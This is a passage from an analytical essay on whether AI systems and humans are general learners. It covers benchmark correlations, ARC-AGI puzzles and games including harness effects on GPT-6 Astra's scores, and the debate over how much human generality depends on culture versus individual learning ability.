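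AI has a further explanation that hardly applies to people, which is that companies try to improve everything at once. Suppose that a company sells five completely separate programs, for law, arithmetic, coding, medicine and chemistry. They share no code or data, and nothing that one program learns can reach another. Other companies sell similar sets. Some companies are rich and spend a lot on all five programs, while others are poor and spend little. If the size of the budget accounts for 87.5% of the variance in each program's score, any two subjects will correlate at 0.875, and by the formula for equal correlations the first component will have a share of

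$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.875}{5} = 0.90$$

Krakauer found the same 90% for his five benchmarks. In this example, the general factor is money. A single score would rank the companies' products very well, even though none of them would have a general ability to learn.

Unlike the five separate programs, a real model uses a single network for all the tasks, so some sharing is very likely. The example shows only that we can't work out how much from the correlations. Removing the date trend rules out part of the budget explanation, since newer models no longer look better merely because they are newer. It doesn't rule out the rest, because a flagship model and a small one released at the same time still differ in how much their makers spent on every subject.

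The results also depend on which systems are tested, and all of these studies compare language models with one another. Including enough systems like Stockfish and AlphaFold 2, which excel at one task and fail or can't attempt the others, would weaken or destroy the positive manifold. The first prediction therefore holds for broadly trained models on written tests but not for AI systems in general, as Deep Blue had already shown.

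To separate the explanations, researchers would have to control how models are trained instead of collecting whatever companies release. They could train several models with the same computing power, give some of them extra material in one subject, and test whether those models also improve in other subjects. If transfer or a single ability explains the pattern, extra training in law should help at least a little with medicine. It would not help at all in the company with five separate programs. If that company added a program for a sixth subject without spending anything on training it, the program would do no better than guessing, however well the other five scored.

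## Do current models learn new tasks or draw on training?

If the company with five separate programs spent enough on a sixth, the new program would score as well as the others. A customer looking at the scores could not tell whether a program had learned quickly or the company had spent a lot on it. Test scores measure skill, but the general-learning concept is about how quickly a system gains skill.

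### Achievement, expertise and intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai (2024) used this distinction in *Defining intelligence* to argue that AI systems had shown a lot of skill but not much intelligence. They defined intelligence, in both people and machines, as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. Achievement is what someone does with that capacity in one domain through teaching and practice, such as passing a bar exam. Expertise is exceptional performance that comes from very extensive practice.

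One of their examples is memory for digits. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two college students practised for around 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits. Testing them only on digits would have suggested that they had exceptional memories, but other research has found that practice with digits doesn't even improve memory for letters. Similarly, people who took a 36-question pattern puzzle test three times got about two more questions right each time. Later studies attributed such gains to familiarity with the test and better test-taking strategies, not to better reasoning.

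AI developers routinely give their systems this kind of practice. According to a review that Gignac and Szodorai cite, 60 questions from a standard pattern test were too few to train an AI system, so developers needed many more of the same type. Language models' training text may also have included test questions by accident. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence pointed more to artificial achievement and expertise than to artificial intelligence.

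That was a fair judgement in April 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released a month later, solved only 5% of a set of unfamiliar puzzles on which two human testers scored 97% and 98%. But it was a judgement based on the systems of the time, and success on tasks that really were new to a system would overturn it.

Gignac and Szodorai also object to defining intelligence as learning. They note that learning efficiency is only one of 17 broad abilities in the most widely used model of human abilities. They also cite a task in which people see two lines for a few hundredths of a second and say which is longer. The task involves almost no learning, yet people who need less time to see the difference tend to do better on complex mental tests, with a correlation of about 0.5. This is a good reason not to treat learning as the whole of human intelligence. It matters less for predicting how a machine will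 handle an unfamiliar job, because the machine will usually have to learn something about the job while doing it.

### Three kinds of learning in a language model

A language model can learn in training, within a prompt and, at least in principle, after its developer has released it.

Training makes lasting changes to a model's weights and is by far the most developed kind of learning. After training a model on text, developers now train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, argues that the resulting models can automate work in any field that they already know enough about and that provides exact feedback on what is correct. If so, the models still depend on what they were taught in a way that people do not.

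Learning within a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model is the same after the conversation as it was before. If a user shows a model three sentences in an invented code and their translations, the model can often translate a fourth, because its calculations take the whole prompt as input. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, credits Tom Brown and colleagues with showing in 2020 that a model with 175 billion weights could learn from a few examples in this way. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning, so they can propose a rule, test it and correct it before they answer.

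A nurse who learns a new hospital's record system in her first week still knows it in her tenth. Lasting learning after release would be more like this, but a language model normally starts each conversation with the same weights. Developers can imitate lasting learning by saving notes and adding them to later prompts, but this preserves only what the notes contain. Test-time training comes closer, because it adjusts a model's weights during a test, using the few examples that come with each puzzle. It produced a breakthrough score of 53.5% in a 2024 puzzle competition, but adjusting to a puzzle is very different from learning a job over several months. The best results of 2026 don't demonstrate lasting learning either, since the model's notes only have to last for one game.

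### How much text does a model need?

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. In 2023 Alex Warstadt and colleagues launched the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, and estimated that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta reported in 2024 training its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At about three words to four tokens, that is roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

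The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model ends up with more knowledge of law, chemistry and programming than any 13-year-old has, and because the child also learns from sights, sounds and touch, which a word count leaves out. Gignac and Szodorai mention a neural network that learned to match many words to objects using only recordings made from one child's point of view. So a fairly simple procedure can learn some of what a child learns from the child's experience, though not nearly as fast.

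Still, a gap of this size is strong evidence that the learning procedure behind language models is very inefficient. The trained model may still learn quickly, just as a person who needed thirty years of education might afterwards pick up new subjects in an afternoon. To find out, we have to give the model a task that its training did not cover.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 puzzle set on which GPT-4o did badly, to measure skill-acquisition efficiency. Each puzzle has a few example pairs of coloured grids. In one public puzzle, the first grid in each pair has green outlines on a black background, some closed and others with a gap. The second grid is identical except that the black cells inside the closed outlines are yellow. The solver gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every cell correct. A solver who coloured every black cell with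 green on two sides might match part of an example, but would make mistakes on outlines with gaps.

The ARC-AGI puzzles require only very basic ideas, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the answer to one should not help much with another. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complicated. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two ordinary people solved each puzzle in the second version without training.

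ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. For example, notes that GPT-6 Astra made while playing a game called s5i5 suggest that some cells work as buttons. Clicking one shortens a coloured part of the picture, clicking another lengthens a different part, and clicking a third rotates something. Players have to discover this by clicking and watching what happens, and they also have to guess the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

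The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game different from the others. To check for overlap, they looked for a single program that could solve two games. If it was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Except in some opening levels, random play should almost never succeed.

A system gets credit for learning quickly as well as for winning. Its score for each level it completes is

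$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions it took and $h$ is the number taken by a middling player among the people who completed the level on their first try. The score for a level cannot exceed 115%. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In the foundation's example of a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches human efficiency on three levels and then gets stuck scores $6/15$, or 40%.

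The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person would. The typical attempt took about seven minutes. Since $h$ leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, a system that scores 100% has done better than many of the people who took part.

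### The course of the scores

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 62.7% or 99.9% |

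The jump to o3 came with reasoning models. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2024), Chollet said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. With 172 times as much computing, it reached 87.5%. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so its score reflected some practice with the format.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.50%, even though models were already doing well on the earlier versions. The low score partly reflects the scoring method. A model that completed two of five levels with three times as many actions as the human would get about 2%. Difficulty with pictures may also have contributed. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text-based rule-discovery games, includes an experiment with text imitations of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. On these imitations, people lost the efficiency advantage over models that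 they have on the original games. The imitations were inexact because some of the original rules are spatial, and five games is a small sample, but the experiment still suggests that the launch scores understated the models' ability to discover rules.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% four months after the launch, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At maximum effort in the more favourable conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems began to win.

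Results from the following month add little evidence about performance on unfamiliar games. *VISTA* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, using software that presents them visually. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports that good software already brings scores on those games close to the maximum. The foundation doesn't accept public games as evidence of progress, because developers can study them and because the foundation has published a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves. Astra's 99.9% score was on 55 games that the foundation does not publish.

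### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to its task. In these games, it sends the current picture to the model and passes the model's chosen action back to the game. A language model retains nothing between requests, so it has only the information about earlier moves that the harness supplies.

With the foundation's standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down. The provider's adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, so Astra could refer to its reasons for earlier moves when choosing the next one. The adapter condensed the history when it became too long.

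With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort tested. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than with low reasoning effort (17.5%). This may be because a model without hidden reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

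The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and reasoning switched off still beat Astra with the standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. The article also warns against the comparison many reports made between the 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol was tested with the standard harness.

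The headline goes too far, though, because the adapter contains no information about the games, so Astra cannot have learned from it what any button does. A better test is to give a weaker model the same help. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and condense its history. The Decoder gives the resulting score as 38.3%. That is a big improvement, but if the two tests were at all comparable, Sol still scored more than 60 points below Astra when both had this kind of memory. The memory is necessary for the top score, but most of the difference between the two models must come from the models themselves.

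A harness can also contain a designer's knowledge of the task. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0.0% on another. Much of the credit for the gain belongs to the researchers, who had worked out a strategy that happened to fit some games. According to The Decoder, Chollet's rule forbids harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. By that rule, the 99.9% counts as Astra's own score. I think that's right, because we don't erase people's memory after each move when we test their ability to learn.

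### Did practice buy the scores?

The foundation itself suspects that training on similar puzzles raised the scores on the first two versions. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC format and solve them, then check the solutions by computer and train the model on the correct ones. After millions of rounds, few test puzzles will be very different from anything in training. The foundation found a sign of such training while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. It gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or explaining that the numbers stood for colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC.

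This makes the scores above 90% on the first two versions weak evidence of fast learning. They may be more like the students' memory for digits. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for because its private games are deliberately different from the public ones. But companies had more than five months between its launch and Astra's test, enough time to make many imitation games. There is also a small risk of leaks because the foundation has to send its test games to the companies' servers.

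Even so, practice can't fully explain Astra's result. Unless the games leaked, Astra still had to find out what the buttons did in each game, and it did so in fewer actions than people usually needed. By contrast, AlphaZero had to play 44 million games against itself to master chess. If OpenAI did train Astra on thousands of imitation games, Astra learned from them how to investigate games of this type, then used that ability to learn the rules of new ones. In Gignac and Szodorai's terms, Astra would have expertise in learning small video games.

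I therefore think the best models of late 2026 do learn new tasks within a prompt, at least when the tasks are like these games, which have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, before small bonuses for winning. Counting actions measures how much experience of the game a player needed, but not the computing behind each action or the trillions of words the model was trained on.

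### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure the effect of practice most directly by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training includes puzzle games. If only the practised copy did well on ARC-AGI-3, practice would explain most of its score. Researchers could then have both copies learn something quite different, such as the grammar of an invented language or the rules of an unfamiliar accounting system. If the practised copy learned these better too, the games would have improved its learning in general. If it were better only at games, its improvement would be limited to what it had practised, as with the students who could remember 80 digits but no more letters than before.

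Outsiders cannot run this experiment, but they can keep designing new tests. The foundation's history shows why the format has to change along with the content. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, leads a widely used overall index. We can hardly use ARC-AGI-3 to tell whether newer models learn better than Astra, because Astra's score left almost no room for improvement. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* recommends tests that contradict familiar expectations and require players to gather evidence over a longer period. A game in which objects pass through walls but not through empty space, for example, would be hard for a system that had learned only what games are usually like.

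To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, testers could run several models with each of several harnesses. If the models ranked roughly the same across harnesses, the ability would mostly come from the model. If the ranking changed with every harness, it would make little sense to say how well a model learns without naming the harness.

A test of lasting learning would need to run for weeks. Testers could give a system fifty jobs that share some hidden rules, with other work in between, and see whether the fiftieth took less time than the first. They would also have to check whether the system could still do the first job at the end. A human worker such as a nurse would pass easily. A model that kept notes might also pass, but only if it had written down the right things before it knew which ones it would need.

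## How much of human generality is social?

A nurse who has to learn a new record system can ask her colleagues, read the manual and draw on many years of schooling. It is hard to say how well she would learn without any of this. That matters because humans are the model case for the general-learning concept, and a person may be a general learner only with help from other people.

There are two accounts of why humans can learn so many things. The first, which we can call the learner account, is that people have an unusually powerful learning algorithm that produces competence from whatever data it gets. Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence* is a well-known statement of this view. The second, the culture account, is that people have a fairly ordinary algorithm but learn from exceptional data. Children grow up among tools, words and methods that other people worked out over thousands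 of years, and they pick these up by social learning, which means learning from others instead of by trial and error. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends this view in *The Secret of Our Success*.

On the learner account, the moon landing shows that a brain shaped by life in Africa can solve problems very different from the ones it evolved for. A defender of the culture account would reply that the landing built on earlier work, since the United States put German engineers who had already built rockets in charge of building larger ones.

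If the learner account is right, an intelligent adult should cope reasonably well in a strange place with nobody to learn from, and young children should already outperform apes at most things. The culture account predicts that the adult will do badly and that the children will stand out mainly at learning from others. The accounts also differ on unsolved problems. If human generality consists of absorbing known solutions, it doesn't guarantee that people can find new ones.

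### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the prediction about children in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were two and a half years old, so they could talk but had not yet learned to read or do written arithmetic. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward when it changed places or choosing the larger of two amounts. The other six were social, such as copying a solution, understanding a hint about where a reward was, or working out what someone was trying to do.

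Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should lead by about the same margin on both kinds of task. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
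| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (what others see and intend) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The averages fit the culture account very well, but a couple of tasks produce much of the pattern. The social learning score comes from only three trials. In one, described in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The toddlers copied her, while the apes tried to bite or break the tube. Without the social learning trials, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks falls from 38 points to 20.

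The tie on causality also depends on one task, in which the animal or child had a single chance to pull in a reward with a stick. About 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. On the other three causality tasks, such as using a noise to locate a reward, the children led the chimpanzees by an average of 16 points, which is not much smaller than their lead in communication and theory of mind.

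Herrmann and colleagues took the children's advantage on these tasks as a sign that humans may have a special ability to understand hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. They still consider it plausible that the ability evolved for understanding people and only later spread to physical things.

*Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (de Waal et al., 2008) objects that the social tests put the apes at a disadvantage. The children sat with a parent, received spoken instructions and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone, behind a barrier, and had to learn from a human. Chimpanzees do learn from other chimpanzees, and groups in the wild have their own traditions.

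Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences applied to the physical tasks too, so they can't explain why the apes fell behind only on the social ones. The tester's species might explain that gap, but the one study that had compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference. The children were also shyer with strangers than the apes were. But Herrmann and colleagues concede that apes are skilled social learners who often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children more often follow the exact method they have seen. So the 86% and the 10% may partly measure a preference for copying. That preference could still be very important, since a learner who copies exactly can benefit from a method without understanding it.

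Later studies using the same tests raise doubts about what some of the tests measure. *The lemur baseline* reports that baboons, macaques and two of three lemur species did better than the great apes on the theory-of-mind tasks. Lemurs are unlikely to understand other minds better than chimpanzees do, so success may depend on something simpler, such as a habit of looking where others look. The species with the largest brains did best on the spatial tasks, however, as the learner account predicts.

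The comparison also depends on age, since the children were toddlers and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. In lecture slides with the same title as his book, *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) notes that humans get much smarter between the ages of two and a half and 25, while apes do not. He attributes this to culture, but a brain that learns better and matures more slowly would also gain a larger advantage over time, and a test at a single age can't distinguish between the two explanations.

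### Explorers who starved where others lived

Adults in an unfamiliar place provide a more dramatic test. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, and couldn't hunt or fish well enough to feed themselves. For a while they lived on fish that local people gave them and on nardoo, a fern they had seen those people use to make bread.

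Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The local people, the Yandruwandha, roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the food less toxic, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* The explorers had copied only part of the process, so they starved even though they ate their fill. Burke and Wills died, but King turned to the Yandruwandha, who kept him alive until help came months later. Henrich remarks that "no general intelligence bailed them out", although any local adolescent could have found food and water.

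His other famous example is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition. Franklin sailed in 1845 with a large, well-equipped party, and ice trapped his ships through two winters. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised families for at least 700 years, as Boyd recounts in *Culture*. A nearby bay was known locally as Uqsuqtuuq, "lots of fat", according to Holmes (2016) in *The Secret of Our Success*.

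The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, writing with Henrich, draw a general conclusion from such cases in *The cultural niche* (2011). They accept that humans may be smarter than other animals, but argue that no individual is nearly smart enough to work out everything needed to survive in even one habitat. Even the simplest foraging societies depend on tools and local knowledge that no member could have invented alone.

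These stories are persuasive, but they are selected failures with several possible causes. A reviewer in Australian Book Review blames Burke's failure on poor leadership and a lack of bushcraft, and names two explorers who had the skills he lacked, John McDouall Stuart and Augustus Gregory. *Cannibalism*, a medical review, mentions that Franklin's men may have suffered from lead poisoning or botulism as well as scurvy. Illness would have made it harder for them to learn. The coast fed small bands of Inuit, but it might not have been able to feed more than a hundred men in one place.

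More importantly, a starving explorer gets very little experience that anyone could learn from. Nardoo fills the stomach and does its damage slowly, so the eater can't tell from a meal that the recipe is wrong. Bitter manioc, a root crop, is even harder to learn about. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that it contains cyanide, which can do serious long-term harm in amounts too small to taste. Even an excellent learner would struggle to link an illness to something eaten years earlier. The stories therefore show that some skills take more experience than one person can collect in a lifetime and that social learning lets people share it, not that people learn poorly from a given amount of experience.

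The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen had better teachers than Franklin. During two years in the Arctic on a magnetic survey, he learned from the Inuit how to live there. According to *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010), he credited their teaching for his success in reaching the South Pole in 1911. His men followed the Inuit practice of eating fresh, fatty meat, which in Antarctica included penguin. Amundsen could not have done this without Inuit knowledge. But nobody had ever lived in Antarctica, so he also had to apply what he knew to a new place, as we would expect from the learner account.

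### Bigger networks and better tools

If skill depends heavily on other people, those with more people to learn from should be more skilled, even if they are no more intelligent. Henrich cites a comparison of ten island societies in Oceania, in which larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. The sample is small, though he reports that the relation held after controlling for differences in environment.

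Henrich also discusses Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there with a toolkit of roughly 24 items. The people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including fishing spears, nets and boomerangs. Henrich thinks innate differences are an unlikely explanation. He argues that a small, isolated population gradually loses skills because each new generation has too few experts to learn from. This is a reasonable explanation of a single case, but his list of missing tools mixes those the Tasmanians lost with those they never had, and some may not have been worth making there.

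Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna tested the idea in a laboratory by asking volunteers to reproduce a picture with a complicated image-editing program. Each volunteer then wrote up to two pages of advice for the next "generation", and earned money for their own results and those of the people they advised. Some volunteers saw the work and advice of one predecessor, and others of five.

By the tenth generation, everyone with five predecessors to learn from was more skilled than everyone with one. A second experiment started with experts instead of beginners. Skill declined over the generations, but it declined more slowly and settled at a higher level in the groups with five predecessors. Each experiment had 100 participants, so the final groups were very small. The design is still better than the evidence from the explorers, because the experimenters changed only the number of people each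 participant could learn from. The result also depended on individuals who could judge which of five examples to follow and combine the best parts.

### Do groups have a general factor of their own?

Some defenders of the culture account go further and treat the group as the problem solver. If so, we can ask whether groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others, as Spearman asked of schoolchildren. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources, and found that groups did show this tendency. In the first of their two studies, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variance, about as much as g does in individuals.

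This collective factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to that of its most intelligent member. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and if no one dominated the conversation. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies, with 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor. How well the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

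Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns had no effect. Riedl's combined sample is far larger, but two of his coauthors also worked on the original study, so a large independent test would help resolve the dispute.

Neither result would show which of the two accounts of human generality is right. A collective factor, like g, describes differences, and the groups being compared all came from societies with schools and writing. The culture account is about why people in any such society can do things that a lone human could not.

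### The case for a general ability in individuals

The best evidence for the learner account comes from the brain. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that evolution supplied a learning mechanism, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that the brain learns nearly everything else. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead see the mind as a collection of evolved modules, each for one problem, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate.

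Its most striking evidence is a 2000 experiment on ferrets. Researchers rerouted the nerves from the animals' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed the edge detectors typical of the visual system, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not quite as well as usual. Some blind people have also learned to find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that they rely largely on areas that other people use for vision, which evolution can't have prepared for this task.

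This is good evidence that one kind of brain tissue can learn several kinds of task, but weaker evidence that the learner account explains what makes humans special, because ferrets have this flexibility too. *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning* argues that other animals probably run similar learning algorithms on similar hardware, perhaps with less capacity. If that is right, a larger brain or a better supply of knowledge has to explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The reference entry *general intelligence* favours an explanation in the brain itself, because humans can learn an enormous variety of subjects for which they have no instincts. But the entry qualifies this argument with "arguendo" (for the sake of argument).

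Comparisons among animals of the same species also support a general ability. In 2017 Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed studies of rodents and primates and found them consistent with a general factor like the one in people. Mice have no schooling or books, so human culture can't create the factor. Burkart and colleagues warned that researchers still had to confirm that the factor reflects general intelligence, especially in primates.

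They also concluded that the evidence favours a cultural explanation of how general intelligence evolved. A young animal that can learn from its elders gets more use out of a good brain, so natural selection favours better brains in sociable species. These brains then help with solitary learning too. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* by comparing Sumatran and Bornean orangutans in zoos, where both species live in similar conditions. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better and explored more cautiously. The theory predicted this result, but the study covers only one pair of species, which may differ for other reasons.

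Apes also depend on social learning more than the toddler experiment might suggest. *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials* combines observations of wild orangutans with simulations and concludes that the young need help from others to learn quickly enough what to eat. Exploring alone is dangerous because many plants in their forests are toxic. Humans therefore share this way of learning with other apes, though they have developed it much further.

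So the two accounts conflict less about how human generality arose than about what it consists of today. Social learning may have helped produce a general ability in individuals, and individuals with more of that ability would have produced more worth copying. The learner account is probably right that individual brains have a real ability to learn. But the evidence from ferrets, mice and orangutans doesn't suggest that a lone human could achieve much with it.

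### Are humans general at all?

Both accounts of human generality assume that it exists. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution made humans good at a narrow range of tasks that matter for survival, and that we think we are general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

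Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human player ever, but computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially hard. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only compared with other humans. They make a similar point about echolocation, which some animals do easily and humans can barely do.

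LeCun's view had already started a public argument. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

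A short calculation supports them on this point. A rule that assigns a yes or a no to every combination of 50 yes-or-no facts must cover $2^{50}$ combinations, or about $1.13 \times 10^{15}$, so there are $2^{2^{50}}$ possible rules. A brain that can store $10^{15}$ bits, which is a generous assumption, has at most $2^{10^{15}}$ states. Even if every state contained a different rule, the brain could represent fewer than one in $2^{10^{14}}$ of the possible rules.

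But the same calculation applies to every computer with that much memory, and a few more facts would defeat any larger one. Nearly all of these rules are also lists without any pattern, so a learner could only memorise them. If a mind had to master such lists to count as general, no mind would qualify, and the word would not help us compare a human with Deep Blue. *general intelligence* gives a related example in which someone picks a long random string and publishes only a scrambled code made from it, using a method that no one can reverse. A trivial program with the string already stored in it can "solve" the problem of finding it and no general intelligence can, but it would be odd to hold this against the general intelligence.

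*General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025) sharpens Hassabis's distinction between universality and generality. It defines universality as competence at all possible tasks, and generality as the capacity to become competent in new domains through learning and abstraction. The essay argues that humans plainly have the latter. By this definition, Carlsen is evidence for human generality, because people did not evolve to play chess but can learn it, as they can algebra and the violin. The fact that machines play better shows a limit on how well humans can play chess, not on the range of skills they can learn.

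Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this answer. They grant that humans can adapt to a wide range of tasks but object to calling that ability general. They think the label leads researchers to make human breadth the goal for AI, and they would rather aim for fast adaptation to useful tasks, whether or not humans can do them. That may be good advice, but they disagree little with earlier writers about what humans can do. Yudkowsky and Soares already treated generality as a matter of degree, and Chollet called human generality limited.

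The reply to Goldfeder and colleagues also has a gap, because nearly all the people who visibly become competent in new domains have teachers, books and tools. Carlsen grew up with a game that people had studied for centuries. His career is evidence that humans with a culture are general learners, but it is not much evidence of what he would have achieved alone.

### Why both accounts can claim language models

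A language model learns from an enormous written record of what people have worked out, so it seems to demonstrate the culture account. The learning procedure is simple compared with the data, and a model trained on random characters would learn nothing about medicine or law. *Limits to Learning* connects Henrich's thesis with scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance varies with the size of the model and its training data, and concludes that data fundamentally limits what we call intelligence.

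A defender of the learner account can point to the same models to argue that culture is useful only to a learner that can absorb it. Much of the written record was available to computers for years before any program could do much with it. Programs that counted which words follow which had plenty of text but never learned to explain a contract. Better networks with more computing power made the difference. Similarly, a parrot can spend decades in a house full of conversation without learning to do accounts.

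Both sides are right about language models because these models combine a powerful learner with human culture. Systems that lack one of the two would be more informative. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying human games, so a powerful learner can sometimes do without culture. But it could practice easily and had a clear score to learn from, advantages that Burke and Wills lacked at Cooper Creek.

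GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar video games is harder to classify. It supports the learner account more than any exam score could, because the games were private and Astra had to work out their rules for itself. But Astra may have learned how to investigate from people's writing, much as Amundsen learned methods from the Inuit and used them in Antarctica, where no Inuit had been.

Social learning in humans and language models also differs in who chooses the sources. Henrich describes evidence that children and adults choose whom to copy, and favour people who are skilled, successful, healthy or respected. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict whatever text it receives, whether or not the writer is reliable. Its developers make some of these choices for it by filtering the text beforehand and rewarding better answers afterwards.

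## What would a concept with social and domain-specific parts look like?

Amundsen learned quickly, but he was already a trained sailor and skier when he arrived in the Arctic, and people there were willing to teach him. The general-learning concept covers only the quick learning. A revised concept would also have to cover what a learner already knows and how well it deals with others. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide intelligence into parts, but they disagree about which parts to choose and whether to combine them into a total.

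### Range and difficulty

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer half the questions in an exam correctly. Ana gets the easier half right, while Ben gets a random half right. We can predict much better which questions Ana will get right next time. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published a measure that distinguishes such cases. They divide general intelligence into capability, which is the level of difficulty a system can reach, and generality, which is how completely it covers the tasks below that level.

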